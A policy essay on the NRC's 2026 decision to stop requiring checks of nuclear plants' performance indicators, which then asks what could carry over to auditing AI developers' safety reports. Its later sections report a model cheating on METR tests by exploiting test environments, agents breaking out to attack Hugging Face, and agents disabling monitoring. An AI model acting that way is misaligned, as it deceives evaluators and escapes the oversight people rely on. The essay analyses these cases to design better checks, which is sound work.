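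An indicator that rarely changes color may still make plants safer if licensees work to keep it Green. The NRC staff defended the MSPI on these grounds in 2012. They agreed the index was complicated but said it had led licensees to make modifications that improved plant safety. That benefit depends on the risk model correctly identifying which equipment matters for safety.

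## How much inspection effort verification received, and why it stopped being required

Checking the indicators never took much inspection time. In the January 2025 edition of IP 71151, the last that inspectors had to follow, the NRC allowed 25 to 31 hours a year for a site with two reactors. The baseline program at such a site took 2,012 hours a year, so verification made up 1.2 to 1.5 percent of it.

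### Hours and schedule from 2000 to 2025

Inspectors had to check every indicator once a year in 2004 and still had to in 2025. The work required for each check changed more than the schedule did, especially in 2006, when the MSPI replaced a simpler measure of downtime.

The baseline program as a whole grew and then shrank. The NRC staff put it at 2,165 hours per site in 2000. *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* adds that it peaked near 2,400 hours between 2007 and 2012. SECY-26-0014 is the February 2026 paper in which the staff proposed the cuts. Crowell, one of the five commissioners, thought the staff were somewhat misleading in comparing only the figures for 2000 and today, because this made the program look almost constant.

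The staff's paper has these yearly totals for a site, before the commissioners amended the proposal:

| Inspection area | Hours before | Hours proposed | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 138 |
| Indicator checks, problem resolution and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | 162 |
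| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 773 |

Indicator checks share the last group with two larger activities. Eliminating all 25 to 31 hours of indicator checks would account for only 3 to 4 percent of the 773 hours saved. The actual saving is smaller because the staff moved some of the time for these checks into plant status, the routine resident inspectors use to keep up with conditions at the plant.

In its public fact sheet *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC says one reason for the cuts is that some areas took "significant inspection resources" and produced very few findings or safety benefits. Verification produced few findings but never took significant resources.

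### From a plan for new indicators to the end of required checks

The change began with two instructions from outside the NRC, neither of which mentions performance indicators. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the deployment of nuclear power, required the NRC to report to Congress within a year on making its inspections more efficient. Section 507 directed the agency to consider eliminating "duplicative or otherwise unnecessary activities" and matching inspection effort to safety significance. Section 5(g) of Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to cut needless burdens and respond to credible risks.

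At first the staff planned to rely more on indicators. In June 2025 they sent the commissioners a paper, SECY-25-0045, that included plans for a comprehensive review of the ROP. They would first develop a new set of indicators that covered more of each cornerstone, then go through the inspection procedures and keep what the new indicators could not reasonably cover. In its July report to Congress, *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), the NRC said it expected the review to save about 30 percent of resources. The plan would have made the NRC depend more on the licensees' numbers, which would have strengthened the case for checking them.

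The staff abandoned the plan soon after starting. Industry representatives told them that the NRC already had access to plant data it could use to target inspections without new indicators. The staff instead reviewed each inspection procedure, looking at the number of findings, the findings per hour, the safety significance of the area, the risk of not inspecting it, and the views of inspectors. They also used artificial intelligence tools to search the procedures for overlaps.

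The result was SECY-26-0014, a 31-page paper dated 6 February 2026, in which the staff made their case against IP 71151 in one paragraph. They called indicator verification a fundamental part of the ROP but argued that it had found little of consequence. Inspectors had also told them that it took more time than its safety significance justified. The staff proposed to retire the procedure and move its "important attributes" into the procedure on problem identification and resolution (IP 71152), the guidance on plant status, and the emergency preparedness inspections.

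The commissioners approved the package with several amendments on 25 March 2026. The NRC memorandum recording their decision does not mention IP 71151, whose retirement was one of many items in the package. On 1 September, the NRC made the procedure reference-only in Change Notice 26-038 and let inspectors decide whether to check indicators during plant status hours.

### What inspectors must still check

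The current instructions for the three places differ in how far they bind inspectors.

| Where the check now belongs | Indicators | Required? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP 71114.05, maintenance of emergency preparedness | The three for emergency preparedness | Yes, every two years | Part of 9 to 11 hours for the whole procedure |
| Plant status | Any | No | No separate allowance |
| IP 71152, problem identification and resolution | Any | No | Part of 90 to 110 hours a year for seven to nine selected issues |

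Only the emergency preparedness indicators still have a required check. Under the NRC's *Maintenance of Emergency Preparedness* (2026), which took effect on 1 July, inspectors must complete one program assessment per site every two years. The assessment's objective includes inspecting the indicator data from that period, as well as matters such as changes to the plant's agreements with outside organizations. Two of the three indicators cover the past eight quarters, so a check every two years can still cover all the data behind their current values. But a wrong color could now last up to two years, instead of one, before an inspector is due to check it.

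Verification carries less weight as part of plant status, which the NRC's *Plant Status* (2025) describes as a responsibility "outside of direct inspection activities." The May 2026 edition places indicator verification under "Guidance" and refers inspectors to the main chapter on inspections, the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), for requirements. If collecting information on a single issue will take more than about half an hour, the inspector should switch to an inspection procedure.

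Inspectors also do not have to describe plant status work in their reports, whereas in 2004 they had to record even a check that found nothing wrong. If a report today doesn't mention the indicators, a reader can't tell whether an inspector checked them and found no problem or didn't check them.

Under the September 2026 edition of IP 71152, the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), inspectors "may elect" to verify indicator data when questions, discrepancies or other signs of inaccuracy arise. They can use IP 71151 as detailed guidance, and they must document the scope of the review and their reason for choosing it. If the inspection hours are divided evenly, each selected issue gets about 12 or 13 hours. An inspector who selects an indicator therefore has far longer than the hour or so that the yearly check allowed, perhaps long enough to question an engineering analysis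 or reconstruct several years of equipment data.

Inspectors now need a reason to doubt an indicator before they review it under IP 71152. The yearly check used to turn up such reasons, such as a doubtful discovery time for a power change. Inspectors also choose only seven to nine issues a year for these reviews, from a pool that includes equipment failures, earlier violations and anything else worth a closer look.

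Other parts of IP 71152 rely on the reported indicators without verifying them. Twice a year, inspectors look for adverse trends in material that may include the licensee's own performance indicators. If an indicator has left Green, inspectors also review corrective actions that were unfinished at the end of the supplemental inspection.

The staff kept part of their promise. Their estimates included extra plant status time for verification, and the instructions for IP 71152 explain how an inspector can still do it. But none of the three places contains a required check for the 14 indicators outside emergency preparedness. Keeping the checks on the emergency preparedness indicators makes sense, since licensees schedule and score most of their own drills. The same reasoning would have favored keeping the MSPI checks, because the licensee also supplies the inputs to that index and no separate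 event report contains them all.

IP 71151 may go out of date because reference documents are exempt from periodic review, according to the NRC's online list *Inspection Procedures*. If the industry guideline changes again, nobody has to update the detailed instructions that inspectors would use for an optional check.

Resident inspectors should have time for some optional checks. The staff estimated that the proposal would free 232 hours a year of the residents' baseline work at a site. The staff expected engineering inspections to use 40 to 80 of those hours and other specialized inspections about 60. That leaves 92 to 132 hours, several times what yearly verification needed, but the staff want to use this time for extra inspections and for filling in at other sites. The commissioners later made the engineering inspection less frequent, which should free a little more time.

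### Do few findings justify less checking?

The argument for dropping the requirement to save inspection time is stronger than it looks from the small number of hours. The 2025 estimates come to about 12 to 23 hours per reactor a year, depending on how many reactors share a site. For 95 reactors, that is very roughly 1,200 to 2,200 hours a year, or about one inspector working full time, not counting preparation and report writing. In most years with published results, the NRC counted no more than one or two errors that changed an indicator's color.

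Those errors also matter less now because White inputs alone can no longer move a plant beyond Column 2. The NRC commissioners approved that change in January 2026 when they voted on SECY-25-0045. Missing a White indicator therefore means missing at most one supplemental inspection, unless the plant also has a Yellow or Red input.

Other inspections would also catch many of the important problems. All the non-Green indicators of the past ten years involved plant transients, which inspectors follow up individually. If a licensee left a scram out of its count, an inspector would probably have examined that scram already. This is a good reason to stop checking scram counts every year, but a weaker reason to stop checking the MSPI or radiation exposure, where a number can be wrong without any visible event. The NRC has also reduced event follow-up. Since September 2025, inspectors do it "as required,"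 and they do not re-examine events they have already covered under another procedure.

The staff measured the benefit of inspections by the number of findings, which weakens their argument. Few findings do not prove that there were few errors, since inspectors read small samples and for years left most minor errors out of their reports. The staff acknowledged that inspections "provide value even in the absence of findings," but they did not describe that value in the paragraph on IP 71151.

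The commissioners rejected a similar argument from the staff for dropping another inspection from the baseline program. Every two years, a team from outside the plant reviewed how well the licensee found and corrected its own problems. Inspectors had made 972 findings under IP 71152 in ten years, 12 of them White, but none of the White findings came from the team visits. Crowell replied that this argument misrepresented the purpose of the visits, which was to judge whether the licensee's system worked before a serious problem arose. Wright, in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, valued the fresh perspective that a team brings.

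The commissioners kept the visit, but made it smaller and moved it to every third year. In *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy estimated that restoring the earlier visit would take 35 hours a year per site, slightly more than verifying all the indicators had taken. The September edition of IP 71152 cut the visit to 64 to 81 hours every three years, or 21 to 27 hours a year.

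In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) made a similar point about engineering inspections. Most of their findings have very low safety significance because inspectors look for equipment or programs that are close to failing rather than ones that have already failed. Marzano concluded that the significance of the findings should not be the only measure of their value. He did not extend this to indicator checks, and the comparison is imperfect because a hidden design flaw can disable a safety system in an accident, whereas a wrong indicator only affects where the NRC looks.

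The indicators still affect where the NRC inspects. In its May 2026 description of the baseline program, the NRC says that the basis for each inspection area identifies whether an indicator applies and what inspections may be needed to supplement it. The December 2024 edition has the same wording. The agency thus removed most of the required checks on the indicators without changing their role in the design of the inspection program.

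### Errors that expected checks may have prevented

Findings also miss the errors that never happened because a licensee expected a check:

**Benefit of checking = harm avoided by finding errors + harm avoided by preventing them**

The staff's figures cover only the first part. If the second part is large, a low error rate is a sign that the checks were working, and the rate may rise once the checks stop.

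As a simplified example, suppose a plant spends 20 hours a year having a second employee review its indicator data, and that without the review the data would contain an error. If the NRC found the error, the plant would spend 200 hours on corrections, an analysis of the cause, and the additional inspection. With a 19 percent chance that an inspector would find it, skipping the review would lead to an average of 38 hours of extra work, so the review is worth doing. If the chance falls to 5 percent, the average drops to 10 hours, and a manager trying to save staff time might cancel the review without intending to deceive the NRC.

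Crowell quotes an adage for new inspectors that fits this concern, "expect what you inspect." He used it to argue that the NRC must keep verifying that problems are found and fixed, but did not apply it specifically to indicator data.

Mandatory checks probably had only a modest deterrent effect. Several known errors came from misreading complicated rules, especially those for safety system downtime, and the prospect of a check does little to prevent an honest misreading. At Davis-Besse, FENOC included its silent siren tests in two quarterly reports even though yearly checks were mandatory and NRC staff had already asked about the tests. The other deterrents remain. Inaccurate data can still violate 10 CFR 50.9, a deliberate falsehood can bring a more severe penalty, and a resident inspector may notice a discrepancy at any time.

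Past data cannot show how strongly the checks deterred errors, because the NRC required them at every plant every year and so left no unchecked plants for comparison. The change in 2026 could have created a comparison group. If the agency had kept checking ten randomly chosen one-reactor sites each year, it would have had 170 checks for about 190 to 230 hours of work nationwide. It could then have tracked whether errors became more common. Random selection would also have preserved some of the deterrent, since no licensee would have known in advance whether its plant would be chosen.

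When checks are optional, inspectors will mostly examine data that already look doubtful. They may find fewer errors because they check less often, or find errors in a larger share of checks because they choose suspicious cases. Neither change would show whether licensees had become more or less careful.

### How commissioners, inspectors and the industry responded

NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said that the changes "right-size our oversight program" and reflect the industry's high level of safety, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). Commissioner Weaver agreed with the staff that better performance justifies less oversight, and cited the falling number of non-Green indicators as part of the evidence (*Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*). The reasoning is partly circular, because licensees supply the data for those indicators and the decision ended most of the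 required checks on them. But Weaver also cited declines in scrams, accident precursors and serious inspection findings, so the argument does not depend on the indicators alone.

The staff had defended using indicators as evidence by writing that they "generally involve minimal subjectivity." That is reasonable for a count of scrams, but harder to reconcile with the 11 FAQs on complicated scrams or the judgments about equipment failures that go into the MSPI.

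The four commissioners do not discuss IP 71151 in the comments cited here. Crowell and Marzano were more concerned about the combined effect of the changes. The NRC was also raising the threshold for documenting an inspection finding, so that minor problems would appear mainly in the licensee's corrective action program. Marzano warned that the cumulative changes mean "greater reliance on licensees to identify and correct deficiencies." The changes also mean greater reliance on licensees for indicator data, although he did not mention this.

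Some NRC staff also objected. One formal disagreement accompanied the paper, but it concerned the new threshold for findings. According to Crowell, a staff member warned in a differing view that the higher threshold, combined with the loss of the team visits, could leave problems unnoticed until they became more serious. The staff's own list of disadvantages includes a possible delay in identifying early signs of declining performance, and possible inconsistency between sites and regions because inspectors would have more freedom to choose samples. Optional indicator checks seem especially open to inconsistency, since one inspector may look at the data often and another not at all.

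The commissioners learned of inspectors' views mainly from the staff, who had gathered them in surveys, focus groups and meetings. The staff did not say in the paper how many inspectors considered IP 71151 a poor use of time. Inspectors are well placed to judge how much work a check takes and how rarely it finds anything, but less so to judge deterrence, because they never see what the licensee would have reported if it had not expected a check.

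The industry submitted more than 40 recommendations on oversight while the NRC was preparing its report to Congress. These included focusing effort where safety significance is greatest and removing duplicate inspections. The NRC found that nearly all of the recommendations matched its own staff's views. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), called the approved changes the most substantial revision of the ROP since April 2000.

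### Reviewing the indicators one at a time

The staff intended to review the existing indicators case by case from January 2026 instead of developing a complete new set. Crowell called the loss of the larger review "a missed opportunity." He had hoped the review would lead to a data-based approach that could also suit the new reactor types expected in the next decade.

A case-by-case review can remove an indicator that no longer gives the NRC much information, such as the one for complicated scrams that NEI asked the NRC to retire in April 2026. It is less suited to finding gaps, because a reviewer who starts from an existing indicator has little reason to look for what the whole set leaves out. It could still help with verification if the staff replaced a complicated indicator with one based on data that the NRC receives for other purposes, because inspectors would then have a second source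 to compare it with.

The staff plan to assess the new inspection program by December 2028. The commissioners also want a broader assessment of the combined changes within two years of the final rules under Executive Order 14300, and they may adjust inspections again if safety declines significantly. Crowell asked the staff to explain by the end of 2026 which measures they would use and what results would indicate harm, but the commissioners did not include that deadline in their joint decision. Scrams and accident precursors would be the safer measures, because the NRC can track both without relying on the quarterly indicator reports.

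## Which parts could carry over to AI developers' reports

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also report safety figures about their own products. They publish test scores, risk assessments and accounts of incidents, which outsiders have had few ways to check. Five parts of the NRC's system are relevant to this problem: written counting rules, a public docket for disputes, comparison with a second set of records, a visible mark on doubtful data, and a legal duty of accuracy. Some could work for AI with few changes, but others depend on a regulator that licenses and inspects the companies, and no US agency does that for AI.

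### What developers report in late 2026

Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and to publish a report on each new model's risks by the time they release it. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. Brookings, a research institute, lists California's deadlines, and Carahsoft, a technology reseller, summarizes those in Illinois. New York's final law keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

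| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 |

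Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditor will check whether a large developer complies with the law's framework requirements. Carahsoft adds that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. Article 101 lets it fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

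At the federal level, the main commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Two signatories could therefore pass very different audits.

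Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The team has six people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings.

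OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced shorter and narrower agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which measure behavior such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

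### Counting rules, and a dispute about cheating

Counting rules need a written definition, a formula and answers for common borderline cases, in a text that both the company and the checker accept. NEI 99-02 is that text for nuclear plants. AI developers have no shared equivalent, although the accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to establish standards. Some evaluators have rules for their own tests, and a case from June 2026 shows how important they can be.

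METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its "50% time horizon," which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. The time horizon estimate varied enormously depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

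| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

How an evaluator counts cheating attempts can change whether tasks fall within a model's time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if the evaluator counts the cheating attempts as failures, 50 percent if the evaluator leaves them out (three of six), and 70 percent if the evaluator counts them as successes. Tasks of that length would then be beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it, or within it, respectively.

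METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but the rule works only if the evaluator detects the cheating. If reviewers in the example missed two of the four cheating attempts and counted them as successes, the success rate would rise from 30 to 50 percent. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

Deciding how to count doubtful cases is also harder for AI models than for most nuclear indicators. When an inspector counts a doubtful scram, the plant looks worse, so counting it is the cautious choice. Treating a doubtful attempt as a failure makes an AI model look less capable. That is fair when comparing models, but it is not cautious when judging whether a model is too weak to be dangerous, because a low figure is then the reassuring one. A model that cheated on a long task might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR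 judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied on other test scores and the long-term trend rather than on the 11.3-hour figure.

The following rule is an illustration. It keeps METR's standard treatment and adds what a reader would need when the three results disagree.

1. An attempt is a success only if the model solves the task within the constraints in the written instructions and without exploiting a fault in the test environment.
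2. An attempt in which the model exploits such a fault or uses a forbidden strategy is a failure, even if the final answer is correct.
3. Two reviewers classify each suspicious attempt separately. If they disagree, it is a failure, and the evaluator reports how many attempts were in dispute.
4. The evaluator publishes the result under these rules as the main figure. Next to it go the number of cheating attempts and the results with those attempts left out and with them counted as successes.
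5. If the highest of the three results is more than three times the lowest, the evaluator marks the figure as discrepant.
6. While the mark is in place, nobody may use the main figure alone to show that a model is below a danger threshold.

GPT-5.6 Sol would get a main figure of 11.3 hours, marked as discrepant because the highest result is at least 24 times the lowest. The factor of three in the fifth rule is arbitrary. Evaluators could choose a better factor by checking how much the three results usually differ for models that rarely cheat.

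Written rules can carry over to AI, but the main change needed is in how long an edition lasts. Revision 7 of NEI 99-02 was in effect for 11 years, which let the NRC compare a plant's performance with its own past performance. A definition of cheating or a set of tasks may need replacing within months as models improve. Each edition should have a number, and the evaluator should score at least one older model under both the old and new editions. Otherwise readers could not tell whether scores changed because of the models or because of the rules.

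### A docket for disputed cases

Besides a shared text, the NRC's FAQ process needs a party willing to put the facts in writing, a public place for the question and the answer, and someone to decide if the parties cannot agree. The METR case would fit the FAQ form. In the hypothetical entry below, the facts come from METR's report, but the arguments are invented and are not OpenAI's or METR's.

| Field | Draft FAQ |
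|---|---|
| Rule in question | Rule 2 above |
| Facts | GPT-5.6 Sol packaged exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. |
| Question | Can either attempt count as a success? |
| Argument for | The figure should show what the model can achieve by any means, since a model in real use may not keep to the rules either. |
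| Argument against | The time horizon depends on how long people take to solve the task. Finding the answer in hidden code is a different task, for which nobody has measured the human time. |
| Proposed answer | No. Both attempts are failures. If the instructions allowed a strategy and the model exploited no fault, the attempt can be a success, and the evaluator should correct the instructions before the next test. |
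| Effective date | The day of approval. Earlier results keep their old scores, with a note that links to this answer. |

The proposed answer includes its last part because METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator who gives vague instructions might find much cheating that clearer instructions would have prevented. The docket would need to include the exact wording of the prompts and instructions, just as an NRC FAQ cites the page and lines of the guideline.

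METR could open such a docket now for its own time horizon, since it wrote the rule and publishes the result. A docket for all developers isn't possible yet because nobody has the authority to decide questions for all of them. If the accord's signatories settled disputes at their own meetings, the result would be like an NEI task force without the NRC. New York's new office can make rules, but only under state law. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee independent verification organizations, and large developers would each retain one to audit them (DLA Piper, 2026). If the bill passed, the licensing agency would be a more suitable candidate, because it could also decide questions the auditors could not settle.

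Publishing details would be a second problem. The NRC was able to publish detailed plant records in its Brunswick answer, but AI developers treat much of the comparable information as a trade secret, and some of it could help an attacker. The docket would have to allow entries that describe an event without naming the company or explaining how an exploit works.

It would also have to be faster, since NRC answers often took months. A developer may have replaced a model by then, although the answer would still apply to the next one.

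### Comparing the figures with other records

A check like the NRC's comparison of scram counts with event reports needs a second record of the same events, preferably one that somebody else keeps.

The new state incident reports would be a weak record to check a developer's public figures against. The developer writes both, so an event it never noticed will be missing from both. The reports are also short. In New York, a report has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. California exempts its reports from the state's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. The public therefore could not compare them with a developer's figures, though the state could.

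Records kept by people outside the company are more useful. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools.) California has sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* includes OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

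Outside records can show an agent breaking into somebody else's system, but not one interfering with the developer's own. The developer holds the logs of those events, and an agent may be able to alter them. Nuclear inspectors worry about mistaken or dishonest logs, but they don't have to worry that a pump will edit the record of its own failure. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes California's point that OpenAI itself reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

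The dispute over the number of incidents shows how hard it is to check a developer's count without access to its records. The attorney general's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and has published detailed technical and independent reports. There is no published list of the 80 incidents that an outsider could compare with another record.

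The comparison can carry over with changes. It already works crudely for incidents that harm outsiders. For internal incidents, a developer would have to copy its logs, as it creates them, to storage that neither its staff nor its agents can alter. Embedded evaluators could then compare the copies with the company's incident list. Illinois's requirements will help a little. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that developers there must publish their summaries in a machine-readable format and keep the unredacted version of redacted information for five years. With the unredacted version, an auditor could at least see what a developer had removed.

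### Marking a figure as doubtful

The NRC's gray mark for discrepant indicators is the only one of the five parts that AI evaluators could adopt unchanged. It requires a public page, someone authorized to add the mark, and a rule for removing it.

METR already does something similar in words when it writes that none of its three figures is robust. But people can easily repeat a figure without its caveats. A reader who sees "11.3 hours" in a chart may never open the report, whereas a gray bar would be hard to miss.

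The recent agreements give evaluators some of the rights they would need. METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI essential to the pilot. If OpenAI removes evidence behind a conclusion, Apollo can tell readers how this affects their ability to judge that conclusion. A standard mark would let readers compare such explanations across companies.

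Not every evaluator has these rights. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. If SecureBio doubted a figure, Anthropic could stop it from saying so publicly. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR writes that OpenAI's review did not change any conclusions.

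The mark would also need conditions for removing it, as the NRC's mark has. For the GPT-5.6 Sol figure, METR might have to repair the tasks that the model exploited, test the model again, and get three results that roughly agree. Without such conditions, a developer would have a reason to wait until people forgot the doubt.

### What the law says about accuracy

A duty of accuracy like the one in 10 CFR 50.9 needs a law, an agency that can find and prove errors, and a test of which errors are material.

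AI developers are already subject to rules that partly match the nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.9. California's SB 53 forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Because it is limited to catastrophic risk, it might not cover a wrong test score. It also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, whereas an honest error can violate 10 CFR 50.9, although the NRC ranks such a violation low. The EU's rule on incorrect or incomplete answers is closer to 10 CFR 50.9, but it applies only to information the European Commission requests, not to everything a company publishes.

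The California lawsuit may show how far general law can fill the gap. The complaint cites unfair competition and public nuisance law rather than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. If the state wins on that point, developers would have to be more careful with any safety assurance they give the public. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

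Materiality is harder to transfer. The NRC can rank an error by how the agency would have responded to the correct number, because the Action Matrix links each color to a response. AI has no such table, so if a developer reported 12 incidents when there were 15, nobody could say which inspection or restriction the correct number would have triggered. A legislature can copy the sentence in 10 CFR 50.9, but "material" will stay vague until somebody decides what the figures are for. The duty therefore carries over with changes, and part of it is already in place.

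An unusual term in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo could strengthen the duty. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. This restricts Apollo, but an attestation is also a specific statement by OpenAI that someone could later prove false. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to give one.

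### An illustration: unauthorized actions per 100,000 agent-hours

The breakouts of 2026 suggest tracking how often a developer's agents do things they have no permission to do, relative to how much the agents run. This indicator would work somewhat like the scram rate. No company or agency reports such a figure under shared rules. The version below only illustrates what the rules would have to cover.

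**Indicator = (unauthorized events × 100,000) ÷ agent-hours**

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Numerator | Events in which an agent used a system, account or data that its written permissions did not cover. A coordinated action by many agents is one event, and the developer reports the number of agents separately. |
| Denominator | Hours in which an agent could use tools and did so at least once, added up over all agents, in testing and training as well as normal use |
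| Period | One quarter, by the date on which the event began, with the date of discovery next to it |
| Records to compare | The developer's list of incidents against copies of network logs held outside the company, complaints from outsiders, and incident reports to the states. For the hours, bills for computing power. |
| Sampling | All outside complaints, every session that connected to an address not on the approved list, and 300 other sessions that the auditor picks at random after the quarter ends |

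Suppose a developer reports 12 events and 8 million agent-hours. The indicator is 12 × 100,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = 0.15. The auditor then finds that agents spent 3 million of those hours waiting for instructions. With the remaining 5 million hours, the indicator is 0.24. A plant that overestimates how often its pumps start has the same problem, and either error shows up only in the records of use.

The definition of an event matters even more. If one of the 12 events were an attack by 500 agents, counting each agent's part as a separate event would raise the count to 511 and the indicator to 10.2, more than 40 times as high. Neither way of counting is wrong, but a company must not be free to choose one after the events have happened.

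Developers could also improve the number without making anything safer, most simply by writing broader permissions. An agent that may use "any system needed for the task" can hardly do anything unauthorized, so the auditor should read a sample of permissions as well as sessions. Another way would be to monitor less, because events that nobody sees aren't counted. The developer should therefore report what share of agent-hours it monitored. The draft leaves out attempts that safeguards blocked, because counting them would make a company with better safeguards look worse. The developer could publish those attempts separately.

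Like the NRC's samples, the random sample of 300 would find common errors more readily than rare ones. If one session in 10,000 contained an event missing from the count, the sample would have about a 3 percent chance of including at least one such session, and the auditor would need about 30,000 sessions to raise that chance to 95 percent. Unauthorized actions are probably closer to the rare case, which is why the draft rule starts with outside complaints and unapproved connections. AI auditors have an advantage over nuclear inspectors because the records are digital and software can search all of them. The random sessions would show whether the search was missing a whole type of event, and they would keep some of the deterrent effect of an unpredictable check.

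The draft has no thresholds. The NRC could base its own on the past results of a whole industry, but only six companies signed the White House accord. Their average would be a poor guide to what is normal, especially if one company's agents write routine code while another's practice hacking in a test environment. Nuclear plants differ too, and the guideline has separate questions for the two main types of reactor, but those designs have changed slowly. A regulator could begin by comparing each developer's results with its own results for similar work in previous quarters. The state laws may also come to cover more models, though not necessarily many more companies. The law firm Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed the laws' threshold of computing power today, but that analysts project about 30 by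 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### Who would do the checking

Embedded evaluators are AI's closest equivalent to the NRC's permanent resident inspectors, but the resemblance is limited. The company chooses the evaluators and agrees on what they may see, and at OpenAI they stay for weeks or months.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Resident inspectors learn a good deal from people who happen to mention a problem, and these terms make that less likely at OpenAI. OpenAI replied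 that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

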